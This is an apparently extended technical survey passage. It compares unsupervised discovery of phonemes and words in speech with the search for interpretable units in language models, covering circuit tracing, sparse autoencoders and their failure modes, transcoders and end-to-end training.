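DiscoPhon is a benchmark for this question. A system receives ten hours of speech in a language that is new to it and has to divide the speech into units. In the easier test, it may use 256 units, and the evaluators map each one to the phoneme it most often coincides with. They have to limit the number of units because the mapping would be perfect if every frame had its own unit. In the harder test, the system has one unit for each phoneme and one for silence, and no two units may stand for the same phoneme.

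The best system that Poli and colleagues trained had an error rate of 62% across six test languages in the easier test, ranging from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin. In the harder test, the lowest average was 120%. Error rates can exceed 100% because extra sounds count as errors, so a word with five correct sounds and six extra ones scores 120%. Extra sounds made up 69% of the best system's errors in the easier test. Its units still contained about 64% of the information needed to identify the phoneme in each frame, but they divided that information differently from phonemes.

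MauBERT shows how much prior knowledge can help. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues took a HuBERT network trained on English recordings and trained it further on 788 hours of speech in 55 languages, with the sounds labelled. They then adapted it to a new language with ten hours of unlabelled speech. In one version, they clustered the network's activations and trained it to predict the clusters of hidden frames, as in HuBERT. In another, they used the network to predict which known speech sound each frame contained, kept the 100 most frequent predictions and used those as the labels.

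| Average error on six languages outside the 55 | 256 units | One unit per phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, clusters as labels | 73% | 175% |
| MauBERT, clusters as labels | 51% | 135% |
| MauBERT, known speech sounds as labels | 34% | 73% |

All three systems predict hidden labels, so the improvement comes from the information they started with. The second had been trained on labelled speech in other languages, and the third also had a ready-made alphabet to choose from. When Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues set the number of labels to the true number of phonemes during adaptation, the error in the harder test fell further, to 38%.

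Finding that number from the recordings is still difficult. For five of the languages, Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues compared MauBERT's 100 most frequent guesses with the sounds that actually occur. The guesses included 57% to 93% of a language's sounds, but only 27% to 39% of the guesses were right. A stricter cut-off gave a much better list, but they needed the correct answer to choose the cut-off.

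### From sounds to words

The Zero Resource Speech Challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2015, include the task of finding words directly in recordings. The data for this task range from 2.5 hours of Mandarin to 45 hours of English. *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* (Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2025) compares a pipeline with a joint search on these data.

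Both systems place boundaries where HuBERT's activations change sharply. The pipeline averages the activations within each segment, sorts the averages into clusters with K-means, and stops. The joint system starts with more boundaries than it needs. After clustering, it uses dynamic programming to choose the boundaries whose segments lie closest to the cluster centres, giving longer segments more weight. It then clusters the new segments and repeats both steps five times. A word counts as found only if both its boundaries are within 20 milliseconds of the true ones.

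| Word score | English | French | Mandarin | German | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.0 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| Joint search | 14.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 9.7 | 24.5 |

The joint search did better in three languages and worse in two, and on English it took 765 minutes instead of 146. Both systems scored low and often found single syllables or parts of longer words.

Further tests on English show that the joint search, as with over-segmented handwriting, is most useful when the first cuts are too fine. Malan and colleagues gave both systems the true word boundaries mixed with many false ones. The joint search removed some of the false ones, which raised the score from 39.3 to 43.1. When they supplied only the true boundaries, it removed some of those, and the score fell from 100 to 93.7.

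The joint search uses its clusters as evidence for where the boundaries are, and the clusters were poor. Even with perfect boundaries, two segments in the same cluster differed in about 31% of their phonemes on average. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering*, traced most of the remaining error to the activations, which vary too much between recordings of the same word.

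However, their best systems no longer used K-means, and the choice of clustering method also makes a large difference. K-means minimises the total squared distance between segments and the centres of their clusters. A word that occurs 500 times contributes so much to this total that splitting it into several clusters can reduce it more than giving two rare words a cluster each. K-means therefore tends to produce clusters of similar size, whereas in real languages a few words are very common and most are rare.

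Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026), in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, compared it with a method that links similar segments and then looks for the grouping that maximises the sum of

similarity − γ

over all pairs of segments that share a group. The constant γ sets how similar two segments must be to belong together. A large group carries no extra penalty if its members are alike.

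Given the true word boundaries in English, both methods produced clusters of similar-sounding recordings. But K-means scattered the recordings of each word over many clusters and scored 40 out of 100 overall, against 68 for the other method. With syllable-like segments that a program had found by itself, K-means scored 20 and the other method scored 37.

Researchers had partly overlooked this scattering because the usual measure compares only segments within the same cluster. Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, add that the measure puts too much weight on large clusters because it averages over pairs. A cluster of 10 segments has 45 pairs, while a cluster of 4 has 6. They built two artificial word lists of roughly equal quality, the first with its errors in small clusters and the second with its errors in large ones. On the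 usual measure, expressed as similarity, the first scored 77% and the second 26%. They conclude that it is hard to tell how much progress the field has made. The 31% figure above comes from the usual measure, while the comparison with K-means uses a corrected one.

In the test with true boundaries, Slabbert and colleagues set the number of clusters to the true number of different words, even for the better clustering method. They describe estimating that number from the recordings as an open question.

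## 2020–2024: choosing a network's units first, then tracing circuits

At first, researchers avoided the problem of finding units by using the neurons and attention heads that the architecture supplies. Later, they used SAE latents instead. In both cases they chose the units before looking for circuits, much as early speech recognisers finished segmenting speech before looking for words.

### Circuits of attention heads

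The best-known circuit of this period explains how GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a task called indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit by hand in 2022. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) summarises it as a two-step algorithm. One group of attention heads detects which name occurs twice and where it appears. This information directs a second group, the name movers, away from the repeated name, so they copy "Mary" to the output. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The largest class has eight backup name movers, which take over if the main ones are removed.

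ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automated part of this work. It treats the model as a graph of components and goes through the connections from the output back to the input. It replaces each connection's value with the value from an altered sentence, such as one with different names. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit.

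The threshold sets the size of the circuit, and the order of deletions can affect which connections it includes. If two connections carry the same information and either is enough, deleting the first changes almost nothing, so ACDC removes it. Deleting the second would then matter, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but doesn't show that the network had another connection that could do the same job.

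A more basic limitation is that attention heads are large units. A head can do different jobs on different inputs, and learning that it matters for a task doesn't reveal what information it passes on.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as the units instead. They released the method in 2024 and tested it on two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. One test was subject–verb agreement. After "The girl that the teacher sees", the model should prefer "has", and after "The girls that the teacher sees" it should prefer "have". The method works as follows:

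1. Take a trained SAE for each attention layer, each layer of neurons (MLP), and each point along the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
2. Write each activation x as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x). The sum equals x exactly, so the model behaves as before, but each latent fᵢ and each error ε is now a variable that one can change separately.
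3. Estimate how much each of these variables affects the model's preference between "has" and "have", and keep those above a threshold.
4. Do the same for the connections between the ones that remain.

Let m be the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". The effect of a latent a on the first sentence is

m(with a set to a′) − m,

where a′ is its value on the second sentence. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every latent, and each SAE for Pythia-70M has 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues therefore approximate it by

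(∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for all latents at once.

The shortcut assumes that m changes at a constant rate as a moves to a′. Suppose a later neuron responds only when a is above 1, and m then rises by 1 for each unit increase in a. If a goes from 0 to 2, the true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the shortcut underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, five of the ten gradients are 0 and five are 1, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the true effect.

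They score a connection from one latent to another by multiplying the change in the first, its influence on the second, and the second's influence on m. They then subtract any influence that travels through a latent in between, to avoid counting it twice in the graph.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the SAEs' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Without these errors, the circuit would have explained a slightly different model. Including them as nodes in the graph shows where the dictionary has missed something that matters. But an error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, so an effect that passes through it stays unexplained.

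### What the circuits explained

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and computed the same faithfulness score as the MIB benchmark, in which 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the behaviour. When the units were neurons, accounting for half of it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes left the model unable to do the task.

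These scores leave out the first third of the network, where latents often respond to particular words that the test sentences did not contain. They also depend on the error nodes. Deleting the residual stream errors severely damaged performance, more than deleting the attention and MLP errors did.

To get circuits that people could read, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause "that the teacher sees" and carry the information about the subject forward to that point. The algorithm is plausible, but both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

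A second experiment tested whether the units were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to label biographies as those of professors or nurses, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They traced the classifier's circuit, and a person judged 55 of its 67 latents in Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B, to be unrelated to profession. The researchers then set these latents to zero. The table shows accuracy on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

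| | Pythia-70M: all | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: all | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Marked latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

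Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect, so the person was better than chance at picking the latents that carried gender. The final classifiers did nearly as well as ones trained on balanced data.

The method takes its dictionaries as given, so the circuits have no influence on them. In the 2024 version, though, Marks and colleagues suggested that circuits could provide a measure of SAE quality, because circuits built from better SAEs tended to attribute less of the effect to error nodes. This measure would penalise a dictionary for missing something that the network uses, but it would not help to choose between one latent for "red square" and separate latents for "red" and "square", because both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations without error.

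### Latents that split, combine and absorb

Bricken and colleagues had already seen one latent split into three in a larger dictionary. The original latent was for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and the three that replaced it were for letters, digits, and encoded text. If SAEs found the network's own units, a larger dictionary should instead add units that a smaller one had no room for and leave the rest unchanged. This splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since a network could use both the broad category and the narrow ones, but it leaves unclear which dictionary size to use to identify the network's units.

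Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added single latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rises if the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Whether the error fell or rose depended largely on the latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, with the dividing line at about 0.7.

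Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match that close in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was only 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as expected, which would be harmless if larger ones only added the missing latents.

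The larger SAEs also recombined latents from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 latents, to test whether a few shared entries could reconstruct each direction. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

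The large dictionary thus contains many combinations of the small one's units, as one would expect, since the sparsity penalty is lower for one "blue square" latent than for separate "blue" and "square" latents. But the ingredients explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses the combinations or their ingredients, and GPT-2 might well have a mechanism that responds to Einstein in particular. The experiment does show that making the dictionary larger is not enough to find the network's units.

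Latents that look right can have another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of one latent for words that start with "L" and another for the word "lion". The first should activate on "lion" but may not, because the second has taken over its role there.

This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial "L" and one for everything else about the word. If the SAE uses a separate latent for each direction, both latents have strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it alone can reconstruct the activation with a strength of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Since every "lion" starts with "L", merging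 the two directions doesn't increase the reconstruction error.

Someone who relied on the first latent's label would conclude that the network doesn't detect the first letter of "lion". The circuit also becomes harder to read, because a later unit that responds to an initial "L" now needs a connection from the general latent and another from each word-specific latent that has absorbed it. Absorption is easy to detect for first letters because anyone can check which words start with "L", but nobody has a complete list of the cases in which a latent that seems to stand for deception should be active.

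### Different latents from different random seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Since latents have no fixed order, the researchers paired them one-to-one across the two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They did this once for the directions that detect a latent and once for the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

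Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained from different seeds on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Many of the latents that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret, so one can't dismiss them all as noise, and any single run will miss some that another would find.

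The result depends on the type of SAE. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. SAEs with the penalty that Bricken and colleagues used agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that kind had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the agreement and larger dictionaries reduced it.

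Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local optima, which also made the results of Baum–Welch training depend on its starting point. Speech engineers could choose between two results by testing them on transcribed recordings, but interpretability researchers have no known correct answers to test against.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that the disagreement is less serious. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in similar form with another seed. Stable latents accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In artificial data, the SAEs repeatedly found the right subspace for a multidimensional feature but divided it differently each time.

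This can happen, for example, if a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Three latents 120 degrees apart can describe any point in the plane of that circle, but so can the same three turned by 60 degrees. The nearest latents of the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's criterion the two dictionaries share no latents, even though both span the same plane. In such a case, the mistake is expecting each unit to be a single direction.

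### Similar scores for an untrained network

An SAE is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, so its latents should look worse if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

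A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. It then judged whether the words highlighted in other texts fitted the explanation. For the control, its judgements were close to chance. For the random networks, they were often about as good as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The gap between random and trained networks was clearer for Pythia-70M.

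A random network still gives the word "lion" much the same activation each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "lion" that is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in the later layers of random models still responded to only one or a few words.

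The trained and random dictionaries therefore differ, but the usual interpretability score doesn't show the difference. In the Apollo researchers' terms, a high score can come entirely from features of the activations. Ablation is a better guard against this error because a random network doesn't consistently favour "has" over "have", so it has no behaviour for a circuit to explain.

### Dictionaries built from known variables

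Makelov and colleagues studied a task for which they had a good idea of the right units. The circuit for indirect object identification depends on three variables: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. They built a dictionary of vectors directly from these variables. The vector for "Mary is the answer", for instance, is the average activation over sentences in which Mary is the answer, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly the overall average plus one vector for each of the three variables.

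With such a dictionary, changing the answer from Mary to Alice means subtracting one vector and adding another. Makelov and colleagues counted an edit as accurate if it made the model choose the same word as pasting in the activation from a real sentence about Alice did. For an SAE, they searched for at most two latents to remove or add to get the same effect. They didn't require the latents to match their own three variables, since a different division might work as well.

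They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, would get a perfect score. Swapping one latent would turn any sentence into any other, but it would overwrite all three variables even when only one was meant to change.

SAEs with the original design did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, including TopK, came close to it. When Makelov and colleagues froze the SAE's directions at their random starting values, performance fell sharply, so the learned directions mattered.

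This is the most favourable result for SAEs among these tests, but the SAEs had a good deal of help. The successful ones were trained on sentences from this one task, and the TopK version used exactly three latents at a time, the number of variables in the known answer. SAEs of the original design trained on general text did worse still. As with the spoken words that Slabbert and colleagues clustered, the method worked best when the researchers could supply a number they would normally have to discover.

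### Circuits of neurons again

The case for SAE latents rested partly on their circuits being much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of this advantage depended on what was counted as a neuron. An MLP layer in a transformer computes activations h, then multiplies them by a second matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the output as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the entries of h. The network applies its nonlinear function to each entry of h separately, which gives these entries a special status that the entries of the output lack.

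On the same agreement task, now in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though SAE latents still did somewhat better. Arora and colleagues then replaced the averaged gradients with an estimate of each unit's effect that treats the nonlinear steps as linear for the given input. This closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The neurons also leave no reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues used the same broad definition of a neuron in the biography experiment, so the weaker comparison may have affected that experiment too.

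In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

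But a small number of units doesn't guarantee a simple graph. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The result removes a reason for preferring SAE latents, but it doesn't show that neurons are the network's units.

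### Circuits that left the behaviour unexplained

David, writing on the forum LessWrong, complained that SAE circuits identified relevant parts without explaining what they did together. David's team applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small and, for each of five prompts, examined the latent with the largest effect on the next word. This latent promoted closing brackets after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the", both of which matched the model's first choice. For the other three prompts, the latent was less specific. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", for example, the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%, but the latent promoted the surnames of various Michaels.

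Even in the two successful cases, the connections leading to the latent explained little. The strongest connections came from latents with no clear meaning or, oddly, from a latent for casual exclamations.

Five prompts are a small sample, and looking only at the top latent is a strict test, because several latents could together produce "Jordan" by each narrowing the choice. But the complaint fits the numbers Marks and colleagues reported for the circuits they could read. David concluded that dictionaries fitted to one place in the network at a time can't be combined into a full explanation, and that researchers need units that span several layers.

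### Several dictionaries for several purposes

Several of these researchers draw a milder conclusion. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of different sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, nobody needs to decide whether "Einstein" or "scientist" is the real unit. The biography experiment supports this, since its latents were good enough to remove a bias, whether or not an SAE trained with another seed would have learned the same ones.

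This is a good answer to splitting, combined latents and much of the disagreement between seeds, because those results are a problem only for someone who expects a single correct dictionary. It is a weaker answer to absorption, because a latent that doesn't activate on "lion" is misleading for any purpose that relies on its label. It also doesn't help with the untrained networks, where the score people use to judge a dictionary was uninformative. And if usefulness is the standard, SAEs have to be compared with neurons, which need no extra training.

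Whether the defence works also depends on what the dictionary is for. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check, for example, that it would never lie. A dictionary that misses more than half of the features another run finds is not good enough for that. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answers has a similar problem, because two dictionaries can give different circuits for the same computation.

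## From 2024: dictionaries trained on what the network computes

A dictionary learned from one layer's activations can't reflect how the network uses them, because its training objective doesn't depend on that use. Since 2024, researchers have tried objectives that do. An ordinary SAE can also make errors within its own layer, when it computes which latents are active on a given input.

### One pass or many

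An SAE's encoder computes the strength of every latent at once, each from its own weighted sum of the activation. Nothing in this step checks whether another latent already accounts for the same part. Sparse coding, an older method, keeps the dictionary D fixed and searches for the best strengths f separately for each activation x, by minimising

½‖x − Df‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

If strengths can't be negative, a simple algorithm starts with all of them at zero and repeats the step

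f ← max(0, f + η[Dᵀ(x − Df) − λ]),

where η is the step size. The term x − Df is the part of the activation that the current latents leave unexplained. Once some latents explain a part, less of it is left for the others, so the latents compete.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the first section show why this matters. Suppose the first two features are active with strength 1, so the activation is d₁ + d₂. Projecting it onto each direction gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so a single pass rebuilds only half of the activation. With η = 1 and a negligible λ, the iterative method also starts at 0.5 for the first two latents, but later steps raise them to 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1, while the third stays at zero.

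Better encoder weights would not help. Let u be the weights for the first latent and b its bias. The latent should have strength 1 for d₁, for d₁ + d₂ and for d₁ + d₃, so u·d₂ and u·d₃ must be zero. But the three directions add up to zero, so u·d₁ is zero too. The latent then has strength 1 on every input, including d₂ alone, where it should be off.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved the general result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If a layer represents many sparse features in fewer dimensions, an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't recover all combinations of two or more features, even where a better method could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns how to do inference once and applies what it learned to every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*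 (2026) points out that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find the best feature strengths for every activation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions a layer needs for linear and nonlinear methods to recover its features. If a network has a million features and 100 are active at a time, then, ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear one needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions.

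An SAE encoder is a little like a speech recogniser that labels each frame separately. Iterative inference is more like a best-path search, in which rival explanations of the same signal exclude one another. But the search in speech also used new evidence from neighbouring frames and the word list, while iterative inference uses only the same activation and dictionary as the encoder. Its sparsity penalty still favours one latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square".

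Estimates of how much the gap matters differ. O'Neill and colleagues used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, and found that more elaborate encoders inferred the features' strengths much better for little extra computation. On activations from GPT-2, an encoder with more layers also gave more interpretable latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with an iterative method on the same heavily compressed dictionaries. The iterative method raised the share of the model's next-word performance that survived reconstruction by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B, but it was about 140 times slower, processing 13,000 tokens a second instead of 1.8 million.

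Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionary was the bigger problem. They tested combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. For example, they trained on the first feature with the second and the second with the third, then tested the first with the third. Iterative inference recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap when given an SAE's dictionary, because many of the SAE's directions were badly wrong.

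These results are compatible because *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well a reconstruction preserves predictions, and a dictionary with the wrong directions can still preserve them. The circularity also appears here, since, as O'Neill and colleagues note, inferring the strengths requires a dictionary, and learning a dictionary usually involves inferring the strengths. Sparse coding alternates between the two to optimize a single score, as Baum–Welch does with boundaries and letters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse coding gave better dictionaries than SAEs on small problems, but that both methods failed to find the right directions when there were many features.

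Latents can also interact in the reconstruction. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) added a component that corrects an SAE's output, partly through products of pairs of latents. If a layer's representation of a red square is more than the sum of "red" and "square", the product of those two latents can supply the difference without a separate latent for red squares. Similarly, Goldwater and colleagues' second model stopped merging many phrases once it could represent how words depend on each other. On one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training the SAE and the interactions together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Adding interactions to an already trained SAE reduced it by 23%.

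Those percentages overstate the case for joint training, because the second comparison started from an SAE with fewer active latents and an error of 0.367. In that experiment the products also supplied less than 5% of the correction, and Claflin thinks a much larger SAE could have learned some of the rest. The interactions only help to rebuild the same layer and don't describe what the network does next.

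### Preserving the network's output

Reconstruction error counts every part of an activation equally, but even a small error in some directions can ruin the network's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made the model perform as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

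Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed end-to-end SAEs in 2024. They replaced a layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network with its weights frozen, and trained the SAE to minimise

KL(p ‖ p̂) + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

Here p is the original network's distribution over next words and p̂ is the distribution after the replacement. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/p̂), is zero when the two are the same. The loss no longer includes reconstruction error, so a latent can offset the penalty for its use only if it helps to preserve the output.

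This solves the Apollo researchers' small x-squared example. That network outputs v·h, where h is the list of ten hidden activations and v is the output weights. Because the output is a single number, squared error replaces the KL divergence. An end-to-end SAE needs only one latent, along v, because the reconstruction (v·h)v/‖v‖² gives exactly the same output.

On GPT-2 Small, end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well. They also needed fewer latents in total, and people found them no harder to interpret. An ordinary dictionary therefore uses much of its capacity to represent structure that hardly affects the output, as the Apollo researchers had expected.

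End-to-end SAEs still don't separate colour from shape. If the later layers ignore shape, an end-to-end SAE can drop it, which an ordinary SAE can't. But if the later layers use both independently, a dictionary with separate colour and shape latents and a dictionary with one latent per combination both preserve the output perfectly. The sparsity penalty then favours the combinations, because a red square activates one latent instead of two, just as it favoured the "lion" latent that absorbed the initial "L".

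A second problem appeared in the layers between the SAE and the output. The final predictions were close to the original ones, but the activations on the way there had moved further from their original values than with an ordinary SAE. The reconstruction seemed to reach the right answer by a different path through the network. Braun and colleagues therefore tested another version, with the additional term

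β Σₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²,

where aₖ and âₖ are the activations of later layer k before and after the replacement. This kept the later activations closer to the original ones, while the SAE remained much more efficient than an ordinary one.

### Predicting what a layer computes

Transcoders use the computation of a single layer instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them in 2024 to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder receives the layer's input x and computes

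z(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), TC(x) = W_d z(x) + b_d.

The loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ(x)|.

A transcoder's training loss has the same form as an SAE's, except that the target is the layer's output instead of its input. Each latent is therefore a small piece of computation that detects one pattern in the input and writes another to the output.

The main benefit is for circuits. With SAEs on both sides of an MLP layer, the influence of one latent on another passes through thousands of neurons and changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. Changing it on that input reveals nothing about whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish ones always do. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later layer is

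zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the direction that the first latent writes and eⱼ the direction that the second one detects. Only zᵢ(x) depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.8, the contribution is 1.6 when the first latent has strength 2, and 0.4 when it has strength 0.5. Researchers can therefore read off a connection once for all inputs, although contributions through attention heads still vary.

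Researchers can guess what a latent does from the weights alone. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the direct effect on it of every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The strongest effects came from endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the latent detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

To check whether this had a downside, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did with few active latents. The SAEs may have been at a slight disadvantage, because the learning rate was tuned only for transcoders.

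Transcoders can distinguish some networks that SAEs can't. Suppose two networks each have an MLP layer with only one unit, which responds to everything red in the first network and only to red squares in the second. For the second network, a transcoder latent for "red" would give the wrong output on red circles, so the transcoder must learn "red square". For the first, a single latent for "red" works, but so do two latents for "red square" and "red circle" that write the same output. A limited dictionary size favours the single latent, but the sparsity penalty doesn't, because only one of the two latents is active at a time. If the layer instead computes separate outputs for colour and shape, the penalty favours one latent that detects "red square" and writes both outputs.

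### Penalising connections

In 2025, Lucy Farnik and colleagues included the connections themselves in the training score. Their Jacobian SAEs consist of two SAEs, one for the input x of an MLP layer and one for its output y. Between them lies a function that turns input latents f into output latents g by rebuilding x, running the original layer and encoding the result. Its Jacobian is the table of derivatives Jⱼᵢ = ∂gⱼ/∂fᵢ, which measure how strongly each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. The training loss is, up to constants,

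‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ |Jⱼᵢ|.

On any input, each SAE keeps only its k strongest latents, so only a k × k block of the table matters. This reduces the compute enough to make the penalty practical for language models.

The penalty can separate quantities that a dictionary has mixed. Suppose a layer passes each of two numbers to its own output latent. If the input latents represent the two numbers, there are two connections of strength 1, for a total of 2. If they represent the numbers' sum and difference, scaled to length 1, there are four connections of strength 0.71, for a total of 2.83. Both input dictionaries can reconstruct the layer perfectly, so the totals differ only because of the computation.

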